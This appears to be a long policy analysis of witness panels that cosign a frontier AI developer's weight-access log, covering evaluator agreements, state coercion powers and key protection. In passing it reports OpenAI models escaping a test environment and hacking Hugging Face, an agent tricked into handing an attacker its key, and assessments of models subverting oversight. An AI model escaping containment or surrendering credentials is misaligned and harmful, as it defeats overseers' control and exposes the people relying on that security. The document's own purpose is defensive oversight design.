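A large network's security business could run a reliable cosigning server, and a specialist assessor might do it with fewer conflicts of interest. Either would be reasonable for one seat on the panel if it had no joint products with the developer and did no other work on the log. An American firm would take up one of the seats that the US government could direct without compromising the panel. AVERI would first need to hire engineers to keep a server running at night, and its time is probably better spent on standards for the log's auditors. An audit firm should not vote in the gate, because it could not later give an independent opinion on decisions it had helped to make.

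Reading the entries is more promising, but the firm needs the right kind of access. Gomez and colleagues compare ways of staffing internal audit, a department that checks a company's controls and reports to its board. They consider outsourcing the whole function the riskiest option for information security, because the outside firm either takes sensitive material away or sees too little to reach a sound conclusion. A team of only employees keeps the material inside the company, but outsiders may not believe its findings. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee head the department and bring in outside specialists when needed.

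A developer could use that arrangement for its access log. The firm's analysts would read entries in a secure room on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. The head of internal audit would be a good first person for them to alert, because that person reports to the board rather than to the managers who run the log. The analysts should also have a contact outside the company in case the board wants to keep an incident quiet.

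Audit frequency is a harder problem. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer could release three models between annual audits. They see automated, continuous auditing as a valuable addition, but it is expensive and someone has to check the auditing tools. Cosigning largely avoids the need for such checks because the arithmetic is simple and anyone can repeat it. An auditor still needs to check the security of each witness's server and signing key.

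An audit firm's most valuable work is looking for routes to the weights that bypass the log, which no cosigner can do. With the board's permission, and without warning the team that runs the log, the firm could ask an engineer to copy a harmless test model in twelve ways, such as through the normal system, from a backup, through an administrator's shell, or from a server's memory. The auditors would then search the log for twelve entries and check how quickly the reader noticed them. If only ten appeared, the developer would know which two routes to close.

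## Nonprofits as witnesses

A nonprofit has no models to sell and no partners sharing its profits, so it avoids the main conflicts of interest that rivals and audit firms bring. Two kinds could serve as witnesses. AI evaluators such as METR and Transluce know how frontier developers work, but they mainly do research and don't specialize in running a service around the clock. Infrastructure operators run such services every day but rarely know much about AI. The best-known nonprofit among them is the Internet Security Research Group, which runs Let's Encrypt and its certificate logs.

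Two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Goodfire, often appear beside METR and Transluce but seem to be businesses. Apollo calls itself a "model evaluation company" in a job listing under the name Apollo Research AI Ltd. Some British nonprofits are also limited companies, so the name doesn't prove that Apollo is a business, but it also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A developer should ask any such evaluator who owns it. The agreement should also end a witness's appointment if the developer buys it, because a subsidiary's cosignature on its parent's log would be worthless.

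### METR's access at Anthropic

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions.

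METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a developer can remove when it has the right to redact. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

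Similar rights have had milder effects elsewhere. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the redacted information wasn't important to its conclusions. In a review of OpenAI's testing methods, METR (2025) made one material change at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to an unpublished draft.

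The redactions also did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced narrower arrangements with four organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's descriptions of their work.

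| Assessor | Arrangement | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a stress test of its monitoring | Under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including questions it couldn't assess |
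| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

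Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Critics say OpenAI promised more. In September, chief executive Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve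 OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, partly because some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model. Apollo may reasonably have thought partial access better than none. A nonprofit negotiating to become a witness would have just as little leverage, unless a regulator or insurer had told the developer to find a witness.

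### Why these terms don't suit a witness

Suppose Transluce cosigned OpenAI's access log under the publication terms of its pilot, and its server received two checkpoints of the same size with different roots. Transluce would have to send OpenAI a report and wait for OpenAI to request redactions. If the entries concerned an unreleased model, it might not be able to publish anything, and unreleased models are often the ones most worth stealing. Transluce could appeal to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the board committee, or go straight to the committee. That process is sensible for a dispute over a paragraph in a report, but far too slow when a theft may be in progress.

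Redaction would also weaken a witness's alarm more than an evaluator's report. When Anthropic removed METR's evidence, readers could still give weight to METR's judgement. A witness makes no judgement, and its only evidence is the two signed checkpoints. If their root hashes were redacted, the developer could deny the accusation.

A padded log's checkpoints contain nothing that needs protection, so the agreement should state that checkpoints and cosignatures are not confidential. It should also let the witness send conflicting ones immediately to the reader, the other witnesses and a named outside body. The 24-hour wait before any public statement could still apply.

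METR's internal rules would need an exception too. To protect confidential information, its staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming the developer even when both speakers know which one it is (METR, 2026). They also mustn't comment on developers based on non-public information. These are good habits for an evaluator, but an engineer trained in them might hesitate to name the developer in an urgent alarm.

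Apollo's rule about conversations would cause trouble for a reader but not a cosigner. An engineer might mention over lunch that her team loads models from a server that the log doesn't cover. Under a rule like Apollo's, the reader couldn't publish this without the developer's confirmation or independent proof. So a reader should be free to report such remarks to the board and the outside body immediately, even if publication has to wait.

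The new agreements let evaluators disclose the conditions they work under, a feature worth copying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. Transluce will set out its conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. A witness could publish a monthly count of the checkpoints it signed and refused, with the dates of any periods when the log sent it nothing. Anyone could then see that a developer had stopped contacting the witness, even if the contract kept the reason secret.

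### GovAI's design questions

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* examines seven questions that an agreement with embedded evaluators must settle. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, recommends that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers set up clear ways to escalate concerns. It also wants assessments to cover the security controls and permissions of AI agents inside the company. This matters for an access log because agents as well as people may request weights.

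GovAI's seven questions are about evaluators, but they also work as a checklist for witnesses. The answers here are suggestions for a cosigner and for a reader.

| GovAI's question | Cosigner | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One named log and its public key | All entries and approvals, for every site that stores weights |
| Information gathering | Only what the protocol sends | Entries, plus written answers from named staff |
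| Duration | Several years, with a long notice period | Several years, with a handover between individual analysts |
| Timing | Every checkpoint, starting before the first real entry | Immediate review of exports; daily review of routine entries |
| Terms of engagement | Signing key on the nonprofit's own hardware | Entries stay on the developer's hardware |
| Disclosure | No review of conflicting checkpoints by the developer | Developer may redact details, but not the existence of an alarm |
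| Escalation | Reader, other witnesses and outside body at the same time | Security desk first; board and outside body if nobody responds within an hour |

Evaluators need different hardware for reading the log than for cosigning it. GovAI favours embedding evaluators with the developer partly because they can then see sensitive material under stronger security controls. But a signing key on a laptop the developer supplied would be within reach of the people and intruders the witness is supposed to check. If METR both read and cosigned Anthropic's log, the six staff in Anthropic's offices should never handle METR's signing key.

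### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

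Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her because she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted when she asked it to remove the access. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

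In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or greatly reducing outside auditors' access.

OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. In a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company described "a significant breach of trust" and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

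OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers' worst fear did not come true, because OpenAI announced the new agreement with METR less than six weeks after their letter. The November agreements limit whom assessors may talk to, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused this.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining staff may be more guarded with outsiders. This would hardly affect a cosigner, whose server only needs checkpoints. But a reader who asks why someone copied a model at three in the morning needs a frank answer, and the person who can give one may worry about losing their job. The agreement should therefore name the staff who may answer, list what they may disclose, and keep a record of the exchange that both sides can consult, so that the employee and the company don't have to rely on memory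 in a later dispute. It should also promise that the developer won't punish anyone for answering within those rules.

### Money, free credits and friends

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This policy is stricter than that of AVERI, the audit-standards nonprofit, whose donors include such employees. METR's published conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't remove.

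AISI donates to METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. If a developer appointed all three as witnesses, two of them would be funding the other. The developer should ask how much of METR's budget comes from each. A minor funder can't give METR orders, though, so this funding wouldn't put the three under common control.

AI companies give METR large amounts of free computing credit, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. According to flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post that attributes the details to METR, the report on the OpenAI incident used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. The METR team also worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled. For comparison, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors could probably replace one company's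 credits, but METR would still depend on the company for access to its unreleased models.

An evaluator therefore has the same reason as a government institute to avoid embarrassing a developer. An infrastructure nonprofit doesn't need access to models, so the developer could take away only its appointment as a witness and any fee.

Personal ties raise similar doubts. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

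METR's November reports weaken the first objection Gyges raised in September, since they contradict Anthropic on a sensitive point. The last objection still stands, because Anthropic offered the access voluntarily. A cosigner's social ties matter little while its server does the signing. They start to matter when a person has to decide whether to report a friend's employer, which is a good reason to make the report automatic.

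A witness's staff may also leave to join the developer. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, much like those Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors. A witness agreement should also require the witness to replace its signing key the same day that anyone who could reach the key leaves to join the developer.

### Whether a small nonprofit can protect a signing key

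METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026 and described both in unusual detail. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the login page silently switched off authentication, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's models, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR (2026) suspects the attacker found the server by looking through newly registered websites, for example in public certificate logs.

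METR overlooked the theft partly because its normal work uses so much computing and produces so many error messages. The credits were free, so no bill arrived and no spending limit applied. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker reached anything sensitive.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through a public website. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data had been added by mistake. The hackers probed the site but didn't find the flaw. An independent researcher found it, and METR paid them a reward.

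Few organisations publish such accounts, so these lapses don't show that METR is unusually careless. But a state's hackers would be more capable and more patient than these attackers. When METR published its account, it had only recently hired a security lead and was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer. Under the controls it described earlier, alerts escalate automatically if nobody has resolved them after 12 hours, which is too slow for a log reader, who may have only minutes.

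In May, after the tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services while it worked out what was happening. That was prudent for an evaluator, but if a cosigning server had been among those services, cosigning would have stopped too. An attacker might be able to stop such a witness from cosigning just by alarming it. Like AISI, an evaluator should isolate its signing server so that it can keep running when the organisation shuts down its other services.

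### The terms that small operators offer

IPng and Geomys, two of the small operators mentioned earlier, need little equipment to cosign. Neither presents itself as a nonprofit, but a small nonprofit or a university could run the same service. IPng limits its staging witness to 100 requests a second and has tested it at 600, with 50,000 logs. An access log that published a checkpoint every ten seconds would use a thousandth of the 100-request limit. At 300 bytes each, the latest checkpoints of all 50,000 logs would take about 15 megabytes, so an ordinary rented server would be more than enough.

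Staffing a witness costs far more than its server. IPng names three operators and offers its witnesses as a courtesy, on a "best-effort" basis. If a best-effort witness failed at six on a Friday evening and nobody checked it until nine on Monday morning, it would be down for 63 hours, almost nine times the downtime that 99% uptime allows in a month. The developer would need a contract that includes an on-call rota, and would probably have to pay a fee.

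IPng promises to support its current witnesses until December 2029 and to extend its commitments every year. Geomys says only that it plans to keep its staging witness running "for the foreseeable future". That is reasonable for a free test service, but a release gate that depends on the witness needs a fixed term and a named successor.

Geomys also keeps the witness's signing key in ordinary software on an encrypted disk, which its staff unlock by hand whenever the machine starts. This protects the key if someone steals the machine, but a restart at night could leave the witness unable to sign until someone wakes up and unlocks the disk. A dedicated security device could start unattended and would make the key harder to copy, though it would have to come from a supplier that the other witnesses don't all use.

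Geomys publishes live statistics from its witness, including the number of requests and the size of each log it has observed. For a developer's access log, these statistics would show the public the activity that padding is meant to hide even from the witness. The agreement should therefore keep the access log out of any public statistics, a change to Geomys's set-up that a public log wouldn't need.

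A university is likely to outlast most startups, and its computing staff may have no connection with AI companies. But its AI researchers may rely on a developer's grants or free credits, and a server that belongs to one doctoral student may disappear when the student graduates. The developer should sign the agreement with the computing department and ask who will hold the key when the present operator leaves.

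### Cosigning and reading by different nonprofits

Infrastructure nonprofits are better suited to cosigning the log, and evaluators are better suited to reading it. The METR team at Anthropic already works on the company's premises with its internal tools, so it could read entries there without copying them to METR's smaller, less secure network. But it couldn't provide constant cover, because staffing a single post around the clock would take about five of its six members.

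Hiring more staff would be expensive. METR recently advertised a cyberforensics job at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, according to flyingpenguin, so five such analysts would cost $2 million to $2.9 million in salaries alone. It would make more sense for the developer's security desk to respond to urgent alerts while a second reader outside the company watches the same alerts. METR's staff could then review weight exports daily and investigate the doubtful ones.

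An evaluator that also wants to cosign could pay an infrastructure operator to run its server. The panel would gain little if that operator already had a seat, because one organisation would then control two signing keys. METR and Transluce would also fill both of the panel's safe US seats. A Swiss foundation or a Brazilian university would often be a more useful addition, even if it had never tested an AI model.

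## What a state can force a witness to do

Suppose a government secretly orders a US developer to send its newest model's weights to a government data centre and to hide the log entry from everyone else. The developer has a release gate and seven witnesses, and both the gate and log readers require five cosignatures.

The simplest way to comply with a state's order for the weights is to copy them by a route the log doesn't cover. Cosigning can't reveal an access that was never logged, so the developer needs to close those routes against governments as well as thieves.

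If the gate guards every route, the transfer needs a log entry. The developer can give the gate a version of the log that includes the transfer and give the reader another that lists a routine backup in its place. The two versions need ten cosignatures in total. If each of the seven witnesses signs only one version, they supply seven, so the government must make at least three of them sign both.

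The government could also leave the log intact and gag the reader. The developer would record the transfer and all seven witnesses would sign the same accurate history, but the only outside body able to read the entry could not mention it. The government would need to control one organisation instead of three. Cosigning still helps somewhat, because nobody can remove the entry afterwards and a court could find it years later. A second reader in another country makes a gag harder to impose. Even if the developer encrypts the entry so that only the domestic reader can open it, the foreign reader can see that the entry exists and ask about it.

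### Four kinds of order

A government can order a witness to sign a second history of the log, stay silent about a conflict, hand over its signing key, or stop operating.

A witness that obeys an order to sign a second history counts as dishonest, whatever its operator thinks of the order. With two such witnesses, the government can get five signatures for the gate's version but only four for the reader's. To get a fifth, it would have to show the reader's version to an honest witness that has already signed the gate's. That witness would refuse, and would then hold two conflicting checkpoints signed by the log. With three dishonest witnesses, the government can get five signatures for each version without taking this risk, and outsiders would probably notice nothing at the time. But anyone who later compared the gate's checkpoints with the reader's could identify the three witnesses, because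 their signatures would be on both.

A gagged witness can still refuse to cosign, so the gag deprives outsiders of some evidence but doesn't weaken the quorum. If a British witness rejects a second version of the log and is forbidden to tell anyone, that version still lacks the witness's signature. Outsiders will hear of the attempt only if a witness beyond the government's reach has also seen both versions, and the developer would take care to prevent that.

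Handing over the key is worse than signing once, because the government can then sign anything for as long as the gate accepts that key. The signer also chooses the date on a cosignature, so the government could backdate one. For the quorum, this still counts as one dishonest witness. Outsiders see only valid signatures, and the operator may not know what the government has signed in its name. To find out, the operator needs access to the cosignatures the gate has accepted so it can compare them with its own records.

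An order to stop signing is the easiest to notice because the reader can see whose signatures are missing. The gate keeps working if two witnesses stop, but closes if three do. The developer might then use an emergency override or accept a weaker quorum, and either could help the government get the weights, though closing the gate doesn't itself hand them over. Such an order can come with little warning, as the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

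### Powers in the United States

The FBI can issue a national security letter without asking a judge first. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* compares these letters to administrative subpoenas. The FBI uses them to demand customer and transaction records from communications providers, financial institutions and credit agencies. It made 47,000 such requests in 2005, up from 8,500 in 2000, and the Justice Department's inspector general found that some had violated the law or FBI policy.

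A national security letter can't make anyone sign a checkpoint. At most, it could obtain the developer's contact details and a record of when the log sent requests. Under the U.S. Code, the gag that comes with a letter for communications records applies to "wire or electronic communication service" providers and their staff. A witness that only cosigns checkpoints could argue that it isn't such a provider. A recipient can also ask a court to review the gag.

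Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) went further by letting agencies direct US companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The section expired on June 12, 2026, but *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they run out, and that the surveillance court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In late November, members of Congress were still arguing over whether to renew the section and whether to add a warrant requirement.

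Whether a section 702 directive could reach a witness depends on who counts as an "electronic communication service provider". According to the legal blog emptywheel, a surveillance court judge in one case looked at the particular service instead of the company and decided that section 702 didn't cover it. The provider had argued that it fitted neither of the definitions the government relied on, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. Under the judge's approach, a cloud company might have to help with its email service but not with the witness it runs.

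In April 2024, Congress widened the definition to cover any service provider with access to equipment that "may be used to transmit or store" communications, with exemptions for businesses such as hotels and restaurants. The same wording remains in U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, a separate part of the law that protects companies from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that the wording could cover almost any US business. A witness seems to fit the definition because it runs a server that stores messages from the log.

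A directive must still be for collecting foreign intelligence, so a US developer's log is an unlikely target. A more plausible target is the log of a British developer with a US witness on its panel. The US government could try to describe a second signature as "assistance" in copying the British weights, but there is no known ruling on anything similar. If Congress lets section 702 lapse for good, agencies can still seek individual FISA orders, which require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The surveillance court can direct these orders to a "landlord, custodian, or other person", so a witness might have to help even if it isn't a communications provider.

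The All Writs Act of 1789 is broader still. It allows federal courts to issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. On February 16, 2016, the FBI used it to get a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a work iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Apple refused and challenged the order. In late March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the order. A judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request a few weeks earlier.

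In 1977, the Supreme Court allowed an order under the Act that made a telephone company help with surveillance, partly because the company was not far removed from the crime and helping took little effort. A witness could argue that it has no connection with the investigation, and that a false signature would destroy the value of everything else it signs.

The nearest precedent for seizing a signing key is the case of Lavabit, the email provider that Edward Snowden used. In 2013, to reach one account, the government demanded the private keys that protected the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 customers. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first delivered the keys on paper in tiny print. After the court fined him $5,000 a day, he supplied them electronically and then closed the company, but a gag order prevented him from explaining why. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 but didn't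 decide whether the demand for the keys was lawful, because Levison had not raised his objections properly in the lower court.

Lavabit's keys could decrypt messages that the government had authority to collect. Because a witness's key can't decrypt anything, the government would have to tell a judge that it wanted to use the key to sign in the witness's name, which is harder to justify.

### Britain's order to Apple

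Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the means to comply with later warrants. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that those means can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator applied. The operator must not disclose the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission.

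In January 2025, the Home Office gave Apple a notice covering iCloud data, including data encrypted under Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for which Apple holds no keys. The notice applied to users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February. Apple withdrew the setting from British users the same month and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

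The US government also objected. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Britain reportedly issued a new order in September, limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

Throughout this, the Home Office refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld its right to do so in February 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The tribunal overrode the refusal on November 19. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found officials had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The notice's contents are still secret. *UK court confirms British government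 served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hold a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

A government can also choose who hears about an order. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quotes a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but not Congress. A witness might likewise get permission to tell its own government about an order but not to tell the log's reader.

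The Act defines telecommunications systems so broadly that a witness's server might count as one. But a notice exists to support warrants for data, and a witness that only cosigns has almost no data to hand over. In its case, Apple disputes whether a notice can cover interception outside Britain and whether the government can use one to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on both points, a foreign witness with British clients would have more reason to worry.

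The notice stayed secret for about a month, but official confirmation took another 21 months. People who knew about the notice leaked it, and Apple then visibly withdrew a product, which gave outsiders a strong hint. A developer can't count on either happening with a small witness, whose disappearance few newspapers would report.

### Powers in other countries

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies demand help from anyone who provides an electronic service with even one user in Australia, or who writes software for such a service. A technical assistance notice demands help that the recipient can already give, and a technical capability notice requires the recipient to build something new. Disclosing either notice can lead to five years in prison. The help can include concealing covert work, but not by making a false or misleading statement. A second cosignature looks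 like a false statement, so the Act's text would give an Australian witness a better defence than a US or British witness would have, though no court has tested it.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep its secrets. The law applies whether or not a witness counts as a communications provider, and a witness would have little chance of resisting an order in court. A developer should assume that the Chinese government could make any witness in China carry out all four kinds of order.

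The European Union leaves national security to its member states, so German and French witnesses would each face their own country's intelligence law. Since August 18, 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let prosecutors and courts in one member state order certain service providers in another to hand over stored data, normally within ten days. Such an order might make a witness hand over old checkpoints but not produce a new signature.

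Swiss law gives some protection against foreign governments. Article 271 of the criminal code makes it an offence to perform official acts for a foreign state in Switzerland without permission, so a US agency would normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help. The article doesn't restrict those authorities. Switzerland has its own surveillance laws, which mainly concern communications companies, and whether they apply to a cosigner is untested.

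The table gives an assessment of how far each power might apply to a body that only signs hashes. Most of the answers are based on the wording of the laws, since no court is known to have considered a transparency-log witness.

| Power | Could it reach a cosigner? | Could it require a second signature? | Could it impose silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security letter | Doubtful | No, only records | Yes, subject to court review |
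| US section 702 directive | Plausibly, under the 2024 definition | Untested, and only to collect foreign intelligence | Yes |
| US individual FISA order | Plausibly, as an "other person" | Untested | Yes |
| US All Writs Act order | Plausibly | Untested | If the court seals the case |
| British technical capability notice | Plausibly, if the witness counts as an operator | Untested, and only to support warrants | Yes |
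| Australian notices | Probably, with one Australian user | Doubtful, given the exclusion of false statements | Yes |
| Chinese intelligence law | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| EU evidence order | Doubtful | No, only stored data | Usually |

### Silence, false statements and warrant canaries

When a witness cosigns, it states which tree it has seen. An order to sign a second history would force it to make a false statement, whereas a gag order would only stop it from saying more. US courts have often upheld gag orders, but they are much more suspicious of orders that force people to express a message. A government can avoid that problem by taking the witness's signing key and making the false statement itself.

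Warrant canaries rely on the same distinction. A canary is a regularly repeated statement that an organisation has not received a certain kind of secret order. If one arrives, the organisation stops repeating the statement. Apple stated in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act. It left this out of later reports, possibly only because of new US rules on reporting such orders. Reddit dropped a similar statement in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.

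A canary can work only where the government can order silence but cannot force the organisation to keep publishing the canary or punish it for stopping. The British ban on disclosing a notice might cover a witness that deliberately drops its canary, because the omission is meant to reveal the notice. In Australia, it has been a crime since 2015 to disclose that a warrant for a journalist's communications records exists or does not exist, which rules out canaries for those warrants. US courts have not settled whether a company may drop a canary while under a gag order.

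Keenan and Basri describe the same problem from the government's side. If officials denied false stories but refused to comment on true ones, people would learn that a refusal meant the story was true. So officials must refuse to comment on both. A canary also needs a strict schedule, because if a witness is often a week late, readers will learn to ignore a missing statement.

Dated cosignatures alone make a poor warrant canary, because the server keeps signing after its operator receives an order. The operator could add a monthly statement that nobody has demanded its key or asked it to sign a conflicting checkpoint, and have two officers in different countries sign it by hand. It would still be a mistake for the developer to rely on this statement, because a government that can compel a second cosignature can probably compel the statement too.

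### Placing witnesses and keys beyond one government's reach

During the FBI's dispute with Apple, Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, argued in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (Freedom to Tinker, 2016) that the case was unusual in being public, and that a government could instead force Apple to sign a doctored update and keep quiet about it. He proposed that phones use CoSi to check updates, with witnesses in different countries. The witnesses would notice if two different versions of iOS were both labelled 11.2.1, or if hardly any customers had received a signed version, and security researchers could then examine the software.

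Like Hardenize, Ford warned that one government could coerce a certificate issuer and two log operators. Checking afterwards for conflicting versions of the log wouldn't protect a phone, because the FBI could keep the phone offline.

In an access log, the gate takes the place of the phone. The analogy is weaker for inspection, because researchers can't inspect an entry they aren't allowed to read. Foreign witnesses can force the developer to keep the transfer's entry in the log, but somebody outside the government's control must also be able to read it.

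Keeping a witness's key in tamper-resistant hardware helps when a government demands the key itself, as it did with Lavabit. But as Freedom to Tinker pointed out, a government that can't copy the key can still order its owner to use it. A witness could put the whole check inside the device, which would store the latest checkpoint and refuse to sign a conflicting one. Its operator then couldn't obey an order to sign a second history. The government would then demand altered firmware from the manufacturer, much as the FBI did with Apple. A device that derives its key from a hash of its own program would prevent this, because altered firmware would produce a different key. The device would also need a counter that nobody can reset, or someone could restore an old checkpoint and have it sign a different history from there.

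Another option is to split one witness's signing key among holders in several countries, so that no government can seize all of it. The holders need the same overlap as a panel of witnesses. Requiring two of three holders to sign is not enough, because one holder under orders could help sign both versions of the log. Requiring three of four is enough if each holder checks the consistency proof and keeps its own record. But a developer that can find four suitable organisations in four countries would usually gain more by appointing them as four separate witnesses.

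Splitting makes more sense for the key that decrypts the weights, because the developer otherwise depends on a single device. Suppose five trustees in five countries each hold a share, and any three can decrypt. One government then can't use its own trustee to unlock a stolen encrypted copy or to stop the gate, but three governments together could do both. The developer's home government may object to giving foreigners any say over a model, and it can still try to take the decrypted weights from the developer's servers.

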